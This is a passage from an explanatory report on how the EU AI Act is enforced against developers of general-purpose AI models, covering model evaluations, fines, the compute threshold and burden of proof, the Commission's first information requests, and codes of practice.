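If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks.

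*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the procedure. The Commission may ask for access to source code, the model's weights (its parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

These rules suit safety tests better than compute audits. An evaluator with the weights can count the parameters, one of the two inputs to the formula 6 · P · D. The weights do not contain the other input, the number of training tokens, and the computers that host a finished model may not be the ones that trained it. To get token counts, chip-hours and utilisation logs, the Commission would have to rely mainly on its power to request information.

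#### Corrective measures and fines

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a developer to take measures to comply, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases that threaten serious damage, the July regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin. A compute gap alone would hardly justify withdrawing a model. The Commission would probably order the developer to complete the documentation or to carry out the duties that go with systemic risk.

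The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A gap alone, however large, is therefore not enough for a fine, but a developer that kept no records might find it hard to show that it had taken care.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In the earlier example of a developer whose honest estimate was 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the penalty had to be nearly eight times the benefit of staying below the threshold. At that ratio, the maximum fine would deter the €20 billion company only if the benefit was less than about €75 million. For a small company that faces the €15 million limit, the benefit would have to be less than about €2 million. Fines must also be proportionate,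 so the Commission would probably not impose the maximum for a small understatement.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can see the documents behind the findings. If the developer challenges the fine, the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase it.

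The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information or another investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. For continuing conduct, the period begins only when the conduct ends. A developer that deletes its utilisation logs after a year could therefore be questioned years later without the best evidence for its defence.

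#### How the threshold moves the burden of proof

The developer's own figure also affects who bears the burden of proof over a model's status. A developer above 10^25 FLOP that wants its model kept out of the systemic-risk category must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Below the threshold, the Commission must justify adding the model. A developer that declares 9.9 × 10^24 instead of 1.03 × 10^25 therefore avoids this burden as well as the duties attached to the category.

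The European Commission can sometimes designate a model without resolving a dispute over its compute. It says the other grounds for designation include the model's capabilities, number of users and access to tools. If the declared and audited values are on opposite sides of the threshold and the logs are not enough to establish which is correct, using these grounds may be quicker than another audit.

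Evidence of intent is more likely to come from people than from measurements. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints channel for companies that build on other developers' models. An engineer who has seen two versions of a compute worksheet could prove a 4% understatement that no outside measurement would detect.

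### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, though sources disagree on the date. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, gives 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. The earlier date must be closer, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

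The Commission's questions to companies do not seem to have been about compute. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models against theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the companies. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

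Neither Euractiv nor Mondaq lists training compute among the topics. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects developers to have checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Compute is one of those criteria, so the AI Office could ask about it, but there is no public sign that the Commission has challenged any developer's figure.

Mätzler also reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some other AI systems under the Act, a company need not answer a simple request. However, Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to supply what the Commission asks for.

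### What a code of practice gains a developer

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, developers may rely on an approved code to show that they meet their duties until a harmonised standard is available. Developers that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Commission must also take into account a developer's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

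Following a harmonised standard gives a developer a presumption of conformity, which is stronger than the support it gets from signing the code. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, and the Commission would need evidence to show otherwise. The code gives signatories a recognised way to argue that they comply, but the Act does not presume that they do.

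Following the code or the standards does not correct a wrong compute figure. Both concern how a developer meets its duties, while the amount of compute helps determine which duties it has. A developer that signed the code and declared 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would still have to notify the Commission if the true total was 1.03 × 10^25.

A harmonised standard could, however, specify how to count compute for the technical documentation. A developer that followed it would then benefit from the presumption for its method, even if another method gave a different total. The Commission could achieve something similar with a delegated act, a detailed rule it adopts under the Act. Article 53 already allows it to prescribe how developers measure and calculate the compute in their documentation, so that the figures are comparable and verifiable.
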